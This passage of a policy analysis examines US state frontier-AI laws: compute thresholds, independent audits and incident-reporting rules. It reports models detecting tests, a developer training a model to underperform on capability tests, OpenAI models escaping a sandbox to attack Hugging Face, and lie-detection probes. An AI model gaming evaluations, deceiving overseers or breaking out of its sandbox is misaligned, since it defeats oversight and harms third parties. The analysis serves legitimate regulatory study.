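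Reinforcement learning has also weakened the link between the size of a training run and the strength of the model. Kaplan was answering a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that labs agree on limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Lower loss is better. Yet IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with capability scored on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

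| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold based on loss would have covered GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A threshold based on computing could have the same problem. GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. SB 53 at least counts the computing used for reinforcement learning, but an operation used there may add far more capability than one used in pretraining.

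Smaller models aren't necessarily better behaved. On Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where a lower score is better, the small Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes such scores harder to trust.

The line may also catch too many models. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and the law firm Orrick warns of "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). These projections may be too high, since McCandlish says people usually overestimate how much computing Anthropic's models need. Covering too many models would also be a less serious error than missing a dangerous one. The harm would be limited because the revenue test would still confine the heavy duties to rich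 companies, and a dozen of them could produce 200 models.

### What the law requires of a model just under the line

A company that has trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold remains a frontier developer, because that status doesn't expire. If Anthropic has trained one such model, it can't escape the law by training later models more efficiently. But most of the duties apply only to frontier models.

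Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue releases its best model yet, which took 8 × 10^25 operations to train. In 2025 it trained a weaker model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer, so it must have and follow a framework, but the framework has to cover only the 2025 model. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the new model. If the new model escapes the developer's control and kills someone, the law encourages the developer to report this but doesn't require it to.

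A developer that has never started training a model above the compute threshold is not a frontier developer, so it has no obligations under SB 53, however much it earns and however capable its model is.

| Duty under SB 53 | Developer has trained a larger model | Developer has not |
|---|---|---|
| Have a framework | Yes, for the larger model only | No |
| Publish a transparency report on the new model | No | No |
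| Report critical safety incidents involving the new model | Encouraged, not required | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using the new model in-house | No | No |
| Follow the special whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Yes | No |

Both developers could cross the threshold later without starting a new model. Another 2.5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.05 × 10^26, and the full set of duties would then apply. A developer that wanted to avoid them could stop training just below the threshold. Illinois's audits wouldn't fix this, because the auditor checks compliance with duties that don't apply to the new model.

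### Capability tests

A capability test would measure what a model can do, so it would rank o3 above GPT-4.5 and would not exempt a model just because it was trained efficiently. Newsom's working group favored something similar. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group wanted to consider benchmark performance, the number of commercial users and the level of risk as well as computing.

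A developer learns its model's benchmark score only after much of the training, which is a problem because California's November plan would have outsiders check models during training. Most benchmarks also stop being useful within years or even months, as models reach the top scores, so Ho and colleagues built a common scale. Their scale makes it easier to compare old and new models, but a high general score doesn't prove that a model can help build a weapon. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could also train its model to do badly on the test.

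Legislators could avoid some of these problems by using capability more narrowly. They could keep the computing test for deciding which companies the law covers, then apply the law's duties to any model that matches or beats the company's earlier frontier models on a published index. This would cover the first developer's new model in the example, but it would still miss the second developer, which has never crossed the computing threshold.

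### Research spending

A spending test would probably cover that second developer. Companies already track their spending, and an efficient lab usually puts its savings into more experiments, so its total spending stays high even when each model gets cheaper. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would also cover some well-funded startups with little revenue so far.

A spending test will cover different developers depending on whether it counts the cost of one model or the company's total. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* reports that New York's first bill applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing. SB 1047 set the same figure for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. A test of total spending, however, identifies companies but not models.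 An online store could spend $1 billion on software that recommends products and never build anything dangerous, so the law would still need a second test to tell that store from a frontier lab.

### The ballot measure's mixed test

Oldham tried to make coverage hard to dodge by using several tests at once. A company had to have substantial AI research in California and meet at least two of six measures of scale:

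1. a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
2. more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
3. more than $500 million a year in AI research spending;
4. more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI;
5. a training run above 10^26 operations;
6. more than 500 employees working on AI.

A developer also had to have a model above a capability threshold set by the state commission. Until it did so, a model would qualify if it took more than 10^26 operations, passed at least three of five types of professional exam, such as those for law, medicine and accounting, or could work alone on complex tasks for more than 48 hours. The second developer in the example could therefore have been covered even if it trained its model efficiently. If it had 600 people working on AI, $2 billion in AI revenue and enough of its research in California, the rules would have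 applied once its model passed three of the five exam types.

Exams suit a measure about job losses better than one about catastrophes, since passing the bar exam doesn't make a model dangerous. A fixed test can also quickly become useless. One of the measure's interim triggers for closer review was a 20 percent improvement on any of several named benchmarks, but a model that already scores 90 percent can't improve that much.

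### Adjustable thresholds

LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the working group's draft, defended thresholds as a way to keep rules proportionate but warned that any number in a statute will go out of date. California addresses this with a yearly review by its Department of Technology. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, and must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. The department can only make recommendations, so the threshold won't change unless the legislature acts.

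Oldham's commission could have changed the capability threshold directly. It would have had to update the threshold at least once a year, and within 90 days of evidence that the threshold was missing risky systems. An emergency change would have taken effect on publication and lapsed after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through the normal procedure. Newly covered companies would have had 90 days to comply. Changing the threshold this way would have been much faster, but it would have let appointed officials decide how far the law reached, and companies would have had good reason to lobby them.

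Officials would still have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Epoch AI concludes that a computing threshold must rise over time or it will cover a large number of models. Kaplan's disclosure, however, is a reason to lower it. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that set the threshold at 10^25, the figure the European Union uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying the company had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

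Sacks has a point about how many models a lower threshold would cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. But if a state lowered the compute threshold and kept the $500 million revenue test, most startups would have to file little more than a short product report. That seems a small burden in exchange for covering the second developer in the example, and it would be the easiest change to write into the existing laws.

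### Models used only inside the company

A model can be a frontier model even if its developer never releases it, because the definition depends on training. A large developer must therefore cover unreleased frontier models in its framework and in its confidential summaries for the state. The public gets no transparency report on these models, even when outside testers have access to them, because giving testers access doesn't count as a release.

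A computing threshold could exclude a developer's most capable model. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. SB 53's duties on in-house use apply to the November model, which may be Anthropic's most capable, only if training it took more than 10^26 operations.

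Outsiders can't easily find out which is true, because transparency reports don't have to include the amount of computing and in-house models don't get a report. The state could require large developers to file that amount confidentially for every model they use extensively, including those below the threshold. This would add very little work, because developers already have to add up the operations to know whether the law applies.

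### Models with downloadable weights

SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its definition of deployment includes giving others a model to copy or modify, so a large developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model must also publish a transparency report. Someone who then downloads the model and removes its safeguards with a little fine-tuning is probably not a frontier developer, and so has no duties under the law.

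Oldham's measure took the opposite approach and exempted models once their weights were freely available, though the developer would first have had to assess the risks of releasing them. This makes some sense because a developer can't monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers, and open weights let researchers and small companies study and adapt a model without asking permission. But SB 53's approach is better on this point, since the exemption would have ended the developer's duties for a model just as any mistakes became impossible to reverse.

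### Evidence that a threshold is wrong

The clearest sign that the 10^26 line is too high would be a model below it that reached one of the danger thresholds in its developer's framework, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. A serious incident involving a model below the line would be another sign. The state may never learn of either, because developers don't have to report on those models. Kaplan's disclosure shows that the line is a poor measure of capability, but not that the capable models below it are dangerous.

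The threshold for models would be too low if dozens of models crossed it and their externally checked risk assessments found nothing serious year after year. If a company with $100 million in revenue released a model as dangerous as those of the largest developers, the revenue threshold would be too high.

Changing the law's thresholds would not close every gap in it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack of another company. CalMatters points to the high bar the law sets for incidents that companies must report, which a lower computing threshold would not have changed.

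## How independent audits work and whether they can be relied on

Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and California has begun to regulate AI auditors. Supporters hope that outsiders with access to internal records will catch problems that don't appear in published documents. How much auditors catch will depend on what they check, who picks and pays them, and how much the company lets them see.

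### Three jobs called auditing

Suppose a developer's framework promises that biologists will spend 100 hours trying to get weapons advice out of each new model before its release. An outsider could do any of three jobs:

1. a framework audit, which checks whether the biologists really spent the 100 hours;
2. a standards audit, which checks whether 100 hours is enough under a rule that the company didn't write;
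3. a model evaluation, in which outside biologists try to get the advice themselves.

A framework audit, which checks a developer against its own commitments, is the easiest kind because the auditor mainly needs records and interviews. But a developer that promised only one hour of testing could pass it. A standards audit would catch that developer if a suitable standard existed, but most frontier risks don't have one yet. A model evaluation gives the most direct evidence about the model, though it can miss problems, especially now that models can often detect when they are being tested.

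In the February 2026 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a framework auditor would have had to decide whether OpenAI's own wording required extra safeguards for that model. A standards auditor would have asked whether any model with a high cybersecurity risk should have those safeguards, whatever OpenAI had written. An evaluator would have tried to measure how long the model could work independently.

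### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly chose something close to a framework audit. Each year, an auditor must check the company's compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of in-house risks and false statements. Section 10 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company did with what it promised. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the rules on incident reporting and whistleblowers, which are in other sections. A company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer has at least 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

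The first audit reports may not appear until 2029. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a developer could hire its auditor in December 2028 and receive the report months later. A very early audit would have little to examine, because the duties to have a framework and to have an audit start on the same day.

An auditor doesn't need a license, but it must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups complained that AI lacks comprehensive ones and called the auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The first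 auditors in Illinois will largely have to work out for themselves what a proper audit involves.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor can't own shares in its client. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The Act doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to a developer it audits, although a court might treat a large consulting contract as a financial interest. The Act also doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

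The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the company has published with redactions. However, the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a leaked description of a security weakness could help a thief steal the model. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare a long safety report with the test results behind it.

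#### What "substantially complied" means

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10, but the Act doesn't define that phrase. A framework might promise ten safety tests before each release, and the company might run only nine. Most people would probably accept that it had substantially complied if the skipped test was minor and duplicated another, but probably not if it was the only test of whether the model would help with biological weapons. The company ran nine of the ten tests either way, so the auditor has to judge how much the missing one mattered.

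Two other provisions make the vagueness less harmful. The auditor must describe any material deviation and the reason for it, even if the overall verdict is favorable, so readers can form their own view. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty whenever a developer fails to comply with its framework, even if the failure isn't substantial. A favorable audit might persuade the Attorney General not to sue, but it isn't a legal defense.

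The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff the responsibility and power to carry out the rules. This may be the most useful part, because an outsider reading a framework can't tell whether the head of safety can delay a release or only advise against it.

#### Who gets to read the report

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state emergency management agency. The Act gives officials only the redacted copy, even if they ask for more. The National Law Review incorrectly describes the state as receiving the full report.

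The developer redacts the auditor's report on the same grounds, such as public safety, that apply to its transparency reports. If an auditor found that a model's safeguards against weapons advice were easy to defeat, the developer would have a good reason to hide the details from the public. But it could then send the state the same redacted version, so officials might learn that the auditor had found a problem but not what it was.

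To fix this, legislators would only have to add a duty to send the state the unredacted audit report, as California's November plan proposes for its verifiers. The Act already exempts any such report held by the state from public records requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to have one.

The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, and a bad report carries no automatic penalty. A developer that fails to have an audit can face the Act's usual fines. The Act lets a developer comply by following certain federal rules instead, but only if those rules require audits at least roughly equivalent to the ones the Act requires.

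### California's registry and its voluntary verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. Both laws regulate auditors, but neither requires developers to have an audit, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

SB 813 requires the Government Operations Agency to designate expert auditors as independent verification organizations. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must describe its qualifications and planned methods. The agency will write criteria covering technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies assessed. It will also write procedures for suspending organizations that, for example, misrepresent their findings or have poor cybersecurity. A designated organization must report each year on its methods and any funding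 changes that affect its independence. It may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result.

The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls this a voluntary framework. A company's main legal incentive to volunteer is a provision that makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case if someone sues over harm from an AI system. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) calls the phrase unclear but says courts may count an audit in the company's favor.

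An early draft offered companies much more. According to the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption. Nobody yet knows how well a certificate would predict safety, and the presumption would have protected companies most when the certifier had missed something.

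They also dropped a plan for a seven-member commission that would have written two levels of safety standard, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for companies that did substantially better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to cover everything from medicine to transport. The signed law instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. California therefore has a process for deciding who is a competent auditor but still no binding standard for how safe a frontier model must be.

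AB 1405's requirements are mandatory, but they apply only to auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Newsom's September order moved the registry's opening up to 2027. To register, auditors mainly supply information about their services, certifications and procedures, which is much less demanding than getting a license. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

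Registered auditors must also follow more specific independence rules than those in Illinois. According to Mondaq, an auditor can't review its own earlier work or assign someone to the audit who was responsible for the same subject at the company within the previous 12 months. Accounting firms in good standing are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

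The rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit is weaker. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The signed law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could deliver a favorable report and ask the company for a job soon afterward.

These protections may not apply to the Illinois audits. A covered audit concerns compliance with California law, so a firm checking a San Francisco developer against the Illinois Act might not have to register in California. The same firm may do both audits, because the developer will probably use one framework in both states.

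California has passed one audit requirement, but for different companies. SB 1119, signed on September 10, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Legislators had earlier removed audit requirements from SB 53, from a bill on bias in healthcare AI, and from a 2025 law on chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of rules on who could audit and by what standard, rather than a lack of interest. The trade groups had made the same complaint when they opposed AB 1405, which now supplies some of those rules.

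### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that wants the contract again next year has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. The ban on payment that depends on results doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer can still hire someone else.

The small number of frontier developers makes auditors more financially dependent on each client. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one. A specialist that earned all its income from auditing five developers equally would lose a fifth of it if one left, and the other four might hear that the firm was difficult to work with.

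Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, and those audits have sometimes failed badly. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding much of its debt. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act let public companies keep paying their auditors, but it barred those auditors from selling them many other services, made lead audit partners rotate and created a board to inspect audit firms.

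Illinois has no inspector to check the work of AI auditors. Their work would also be harder to inspect than that of accountants, who follow detailed rules on what counts as a debt, which an inspector can use to tell a bad audit from a good one. But an inspector could still check basic things, such as whether an auditor had read the test results or just taken the company's word for them.

The best evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was often above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid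 them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most. It also relied on remeasuring a chimney's emissions, and nobody can measure a model's danger so simply. The comparison holds better for framework audits, because a second auditor could check the same records to see whether the first had overlooked a test the developer had skipped.

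State licensing is a moderate alternative to the Illinois system. The company still chooses its auditor, but only from a list of licensed ones, and an auditor that goes easy on clients could lose its license and all its work. The FRONTIER Act would take this approach for the largest developers. How well this threat works depends on whether the state can notice lenient audits, which would be hard for an official who sees only redacted reports.

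If the state assigned auditors to developers, an option in California's November report, an auditor's next contract would not depend on giving the developer a favorable report. Developers can fairly object that they need to trust anyone who reads about their security, and that officials might send someone who doesn't understand the technology. The state could answer both objections by assigning only licensed auditors and letting a company reject one for a specific conflict of interest.

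How auditors are paid matters as much as who chooses them, because an assigned auditor may still depend on the company if the company sets the fee. A June 2026 policy framework from Anthropic, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed government funding or a shared pool to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. Illinois could create such a pool with few administrative changes, since the Act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the Act.

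Assigning auditors from a licensed list and paying them from a pooled fund is probably the best of these options. It deals with the pressure that the Gujarat experiment exposed, and it shouldn't be hard to administer with so few developers to cover. But the auditors would still depend on the company for access to information.

### How much an auditor needs to see

A company can offer outside investigators very little, as the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face attack shows. Three researchers conducted the only outside investigation of the breach, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

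Companies have real reasons to limit auditors' access, since even someone who can only send a model questions may be able to extract some of its training data or use its answers to train a rival. Auditors also need enough examples to test and enough computing power to analyze them, but the usual argument between auditors and companies is only about access. Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far access, examples and computing power can make up for one another.

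The researchers used small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for auditors. Each probe learned to answer one audit question from a limited amount of information about another model. They varied how much of the model's inner workings the probe could see, how many of the model's responses it had, and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the probabilities or raw score behind the answer. Further levels added the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of calculation between question and answer, starting with the layer nearest the output.

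| Audit question | Models tested | What helped most | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More responses and a larger probe | With larger probes, more responses cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10; more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Did the developer pass off the response to a different question as the real one? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to the inner workings | 0.50 with answers alone; full access added about 0.19 on average |
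| Is the model lying? | Four language models | Access to one hidden layer | The first hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less |

In the last two rows, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Unequal treatment shows up in a model's answers, so an auditor who can ask enough questions doesn't need to look inside the model. In 2020, ordinary users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. Substituted answers are much harder to spot from outside. In the experiment, they were real outputs that the same model had given to similar questions, and seeing more of them did not help a probe that had access only to answers.

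The lie detection results are the most relevant to frontier models. A probe with 3,000 examples but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 examples and one hidden layer. A probe with both 3,000 examples and a hidden layer scored 0.98. At least for this task, a company that refuses access to its model's hidden layers could partly compensate by supplying many more examples. Because the deeper layers added so little, an auditor might get most of the benefit of access without seeing everything a company wants to protect.

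But the probes did poorly on unfamiliar lies. The researchers had trained them on models told to deceive. With the most data and full access, the probes scored 0.99 on that kind of lie but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. On one kind, some probes were no better than guessing. Training on more examples often made the problem worse, probably because the probes became too specialized. A lie detector that works perfectly on the examples in a certification test could therefore miss important lies of other kinds.

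These numbers are a poor basis for legal requirements because the first two experiments used tiny models, the language models in the third were far from the frontier, and a better method might get more out of the same access. The best level of access also varied between language models. The main lesson for legislators is that an auditor's access should depend on the question the audit is meant to answer. An auditor trying to find out whether a model is hiding something needs access to its internals, while one checking for bias may be better off with a larger testing budget.

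The experiments are less relevant to the Illinois audit, which relies mainly on documents, and the researchers didn't test how much internal records and logs help. Illinois gives auditors the "materials" they reasonably need, but it isn't clear whether those include the model itself. An auditor could argue that they do, because a developer may promise in its framework that safeguards will stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and the surest way to check is to send the model some dangerous requests.

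Greater access can also make evaluators less independent. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few evaluators who work inside companies and have deep access, to many outsiders who are more independent but see much less. Someone who works in a lab every day will learn more about it, but may also start to think like the people there. A state could use both, with evaluators inside the lab and a separate body checking a sample of their work.

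### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City has required independent audits of some AI hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer that uses such a tool to screen job applicants must have it audited for race and sex bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

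For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may have broken the law, but outsiders usually couldn't tell, because the law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

This failure probably won't recur in Illinois. A city can't easily find out which of its many thousands of employers use a screening tool, but the frontier developers are well known, and Illinois will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements, so a missing audit would be obvious. The possible penalty is also much larger than New York City's fines, which start at $500.

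*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the New York law had not created an effective auditing regime. The law did not clearly define who counted as an independent auditor, and people in the industry disagreed widely about it. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. Auditors, software vendors and employers therefore decided in practice what the law meant, in ways that failed to protect job applicants.

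Illinois has left similar gaps by not defining "substantially complied" and by relying on auditing standards that don't yet exist. Its auditors will have a stronger right to see internal material than New York's had. But the same few companies will hire them every year, so the auditors will probably settle on interpretations those companies find acceptable. The state could prevent this by publishing its own guidance before the first audits begin.

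### The shortage of auditors

The trade groups are probably right that there is a shortage of auditors, but it is a bigger problem for continuous testing than for annual audits. Illinois will need only one framework audit a year from each of perhaps half a dozen companies. A large accounting firm could carry one out with a few outside experts, which the Act allows. Continuous testing inside every lab, as proposed in California's November plan, would need far more people with rare skills.

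Demand for auditors is also growing before supply has caught up. The signatories of the White House Accord will hire auditors more than a year before Illinois requires it. They will compete for mostly the same people, and a company that moves early may get the best ones. If these first contracts set the pattern for what auditors can see and publish, state officials may find it hard to require more later.

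Few people will train as auditors if no company has to hire one, so waiting for a mature profession before requiring audits wouldn't solve the problem. Illinois has created demand by requiring audits and has given companies until 2028 to prepare. California is trying to improve the supply of auditors first. The two approaches could work well together if Illinois developers choose auditors from California's list, although neither state requires them to.

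A shortage makes it more likely that accountants will do most of the auditing. They know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they are less likely to notice that a test for deception was badly designed. If their report covered the paperwork thoroughly, readers could think someone had checked the science too.

### The risk of false assurance

An auditor could truthfully report that a developer had substantially complied with Illinois law even if its framework was very weak, as the Future of Life Institute's panel judged xAI's to be. Readers might take such a report to mean that the developer's models were safe.

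Yearly audits could strengthen developers' incentive to write vague frameworks. They make a broken commitment more likely to be discovered, so a cautious lawyer might replace "100 hours of testing" with "appropriate testing". Only a standard set outside the company would remove that incentive.

Supporters of audits can reply that relying on the company's own account is worse, because an auditor can at least discover that a company didn't do what it promised, including with models used only in-house. That argument is strong for claims an auditor can verify from records, but weak on whether the model is dangerous, which is the question most people care about.

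Anthropic's June framework would do more to prevent misunderstanding than the Illinois rules. It would have evaluators publish their own review of a developer's risk report, saying whether they disagreed with its main conclusions and whether the company's redactions were appropriate. Confidentiality rules would still protect trade secrets and national security, but evaluators could otherwise publish their concerns. In Illinois, the company publishes the report and writes the summary that most people will read.

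Illinois could make a simpler improvement by adopting a rule from California's AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to describe the limitations of each audit. Illinois requires only a description of the method and the kinds of information reviewed. If developers also had to repeat the limitations in their public summaries, readers could quickly tell whether the auditor had tested the model or only read about it.

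## How fast incidents must be reported and what counts as one

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but OpenAI never had to report its models' attack on Hugging Face. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A much shorter deadline would not have required OpenAI to report it either.

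A state can miss a dangerous incident because the incident falls outside the legal definition, because the reporting deadline is too long, or because the developer doesn't notice it. These problems need different solutions, and the length of the state deadline was not the main problem in the best-known cases of 2026.

### The parts of a reporting rule

SB 53's reporting rule has seven parts, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

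1. The triggering event is a critical safety incident involving one of the developer's frontier models.
2. The clock starts when the developer discovers the incident.
3. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
4. The recipient is the Office of Emergency Services or, for an imminent risk, a suitable authority such as the police.
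5. The contents are the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved in-house use of the model.
6. The report is exempt from public records requests, but the office or the Attorney General may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.
7. As follow-up, the office must review the report, and the developer may amend it.

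A developer could write such a report in an hour. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, estimate the damage or describe how it will prevent a repeat. The reporting rule also doesn't require it to send an update if it learns more later.

New York and Illinois require reports with much the same contents. In New York the report goes to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois it goes to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. None of the three reporting rules requires a developer to notify the public or the organization its model attacked. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's data breach rule, which requires a hacked company to disclose the breach.

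Victims can report incidents themselves, because the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* takes confidential reports from the public as well as from developers. Hugging Face could have filed one, but Cal OES is required to review only the developers' reports.

The public will learn about incidents mainly from yearly summaries, which start on January 1, 2027 in California, a year later in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. The summaries must be anonymous. Because there are only about half a dozen large developers, the office may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

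All three states can accept a report made under an equally strict federal rule in place of one made under their own. New York would still receive a copy at the same time as the federal authorities. California's law, as codified in Counsel Stack, has no such requirement, so the state's office might never learn of an incident that a developer reported only to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would partly solve this by letting state attorneys general sign up to receive the federal reports.

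### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's bill match California's almost word for word. An event counts only if it is one of these:

1. death or bodily injury that results from "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights";
2. "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
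3. death or bodily injury caused by "loss of control of a frontier model";
4. a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

The laws differ in the wording around the definition. New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, while California's has no such limit, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). California and Illinois also encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but New York doesn't.

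The injury requirement produces odd results. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until someone got hurt, and by then the state would have lost its best chance to prepare. But if a developer lost control of a robot running on a frontier model and the robot broke someone's finger, the developer would have to report the incident, because the law doesn't require the injury to be serious.

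The category for catastrophic risk is probably even narrower. A developer could argue that such a risk materializes only when more than 50 people are killed or seriously hurt, or when damage exceeds $1 billion. A disaster of that size would be public knowledge without a confidential report.

Earlier versions of both states' laws covered more incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025) records that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". New York's first version of the RAISE Act covered any listed event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". According to the National Law Review, the listed events included the escape of model weights and a critical failure of technical controls. The New York State Senate's text also listed a model acting on its own without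 a user's request. That version would very probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but Hochul replaced it in March 2026, about four months before the attack.

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack too. Wiener wrote both California bills, so he has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but members of the legislature have also criticized the definition that survived in SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that when SB 53 passed, it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met its thresholds for a report.

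A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is reasonable to exclude incidents that don't threaten the public, such as a stolen laptop, but a definition can do that and still cover a model that breaks into another company.

#### A definition without injury

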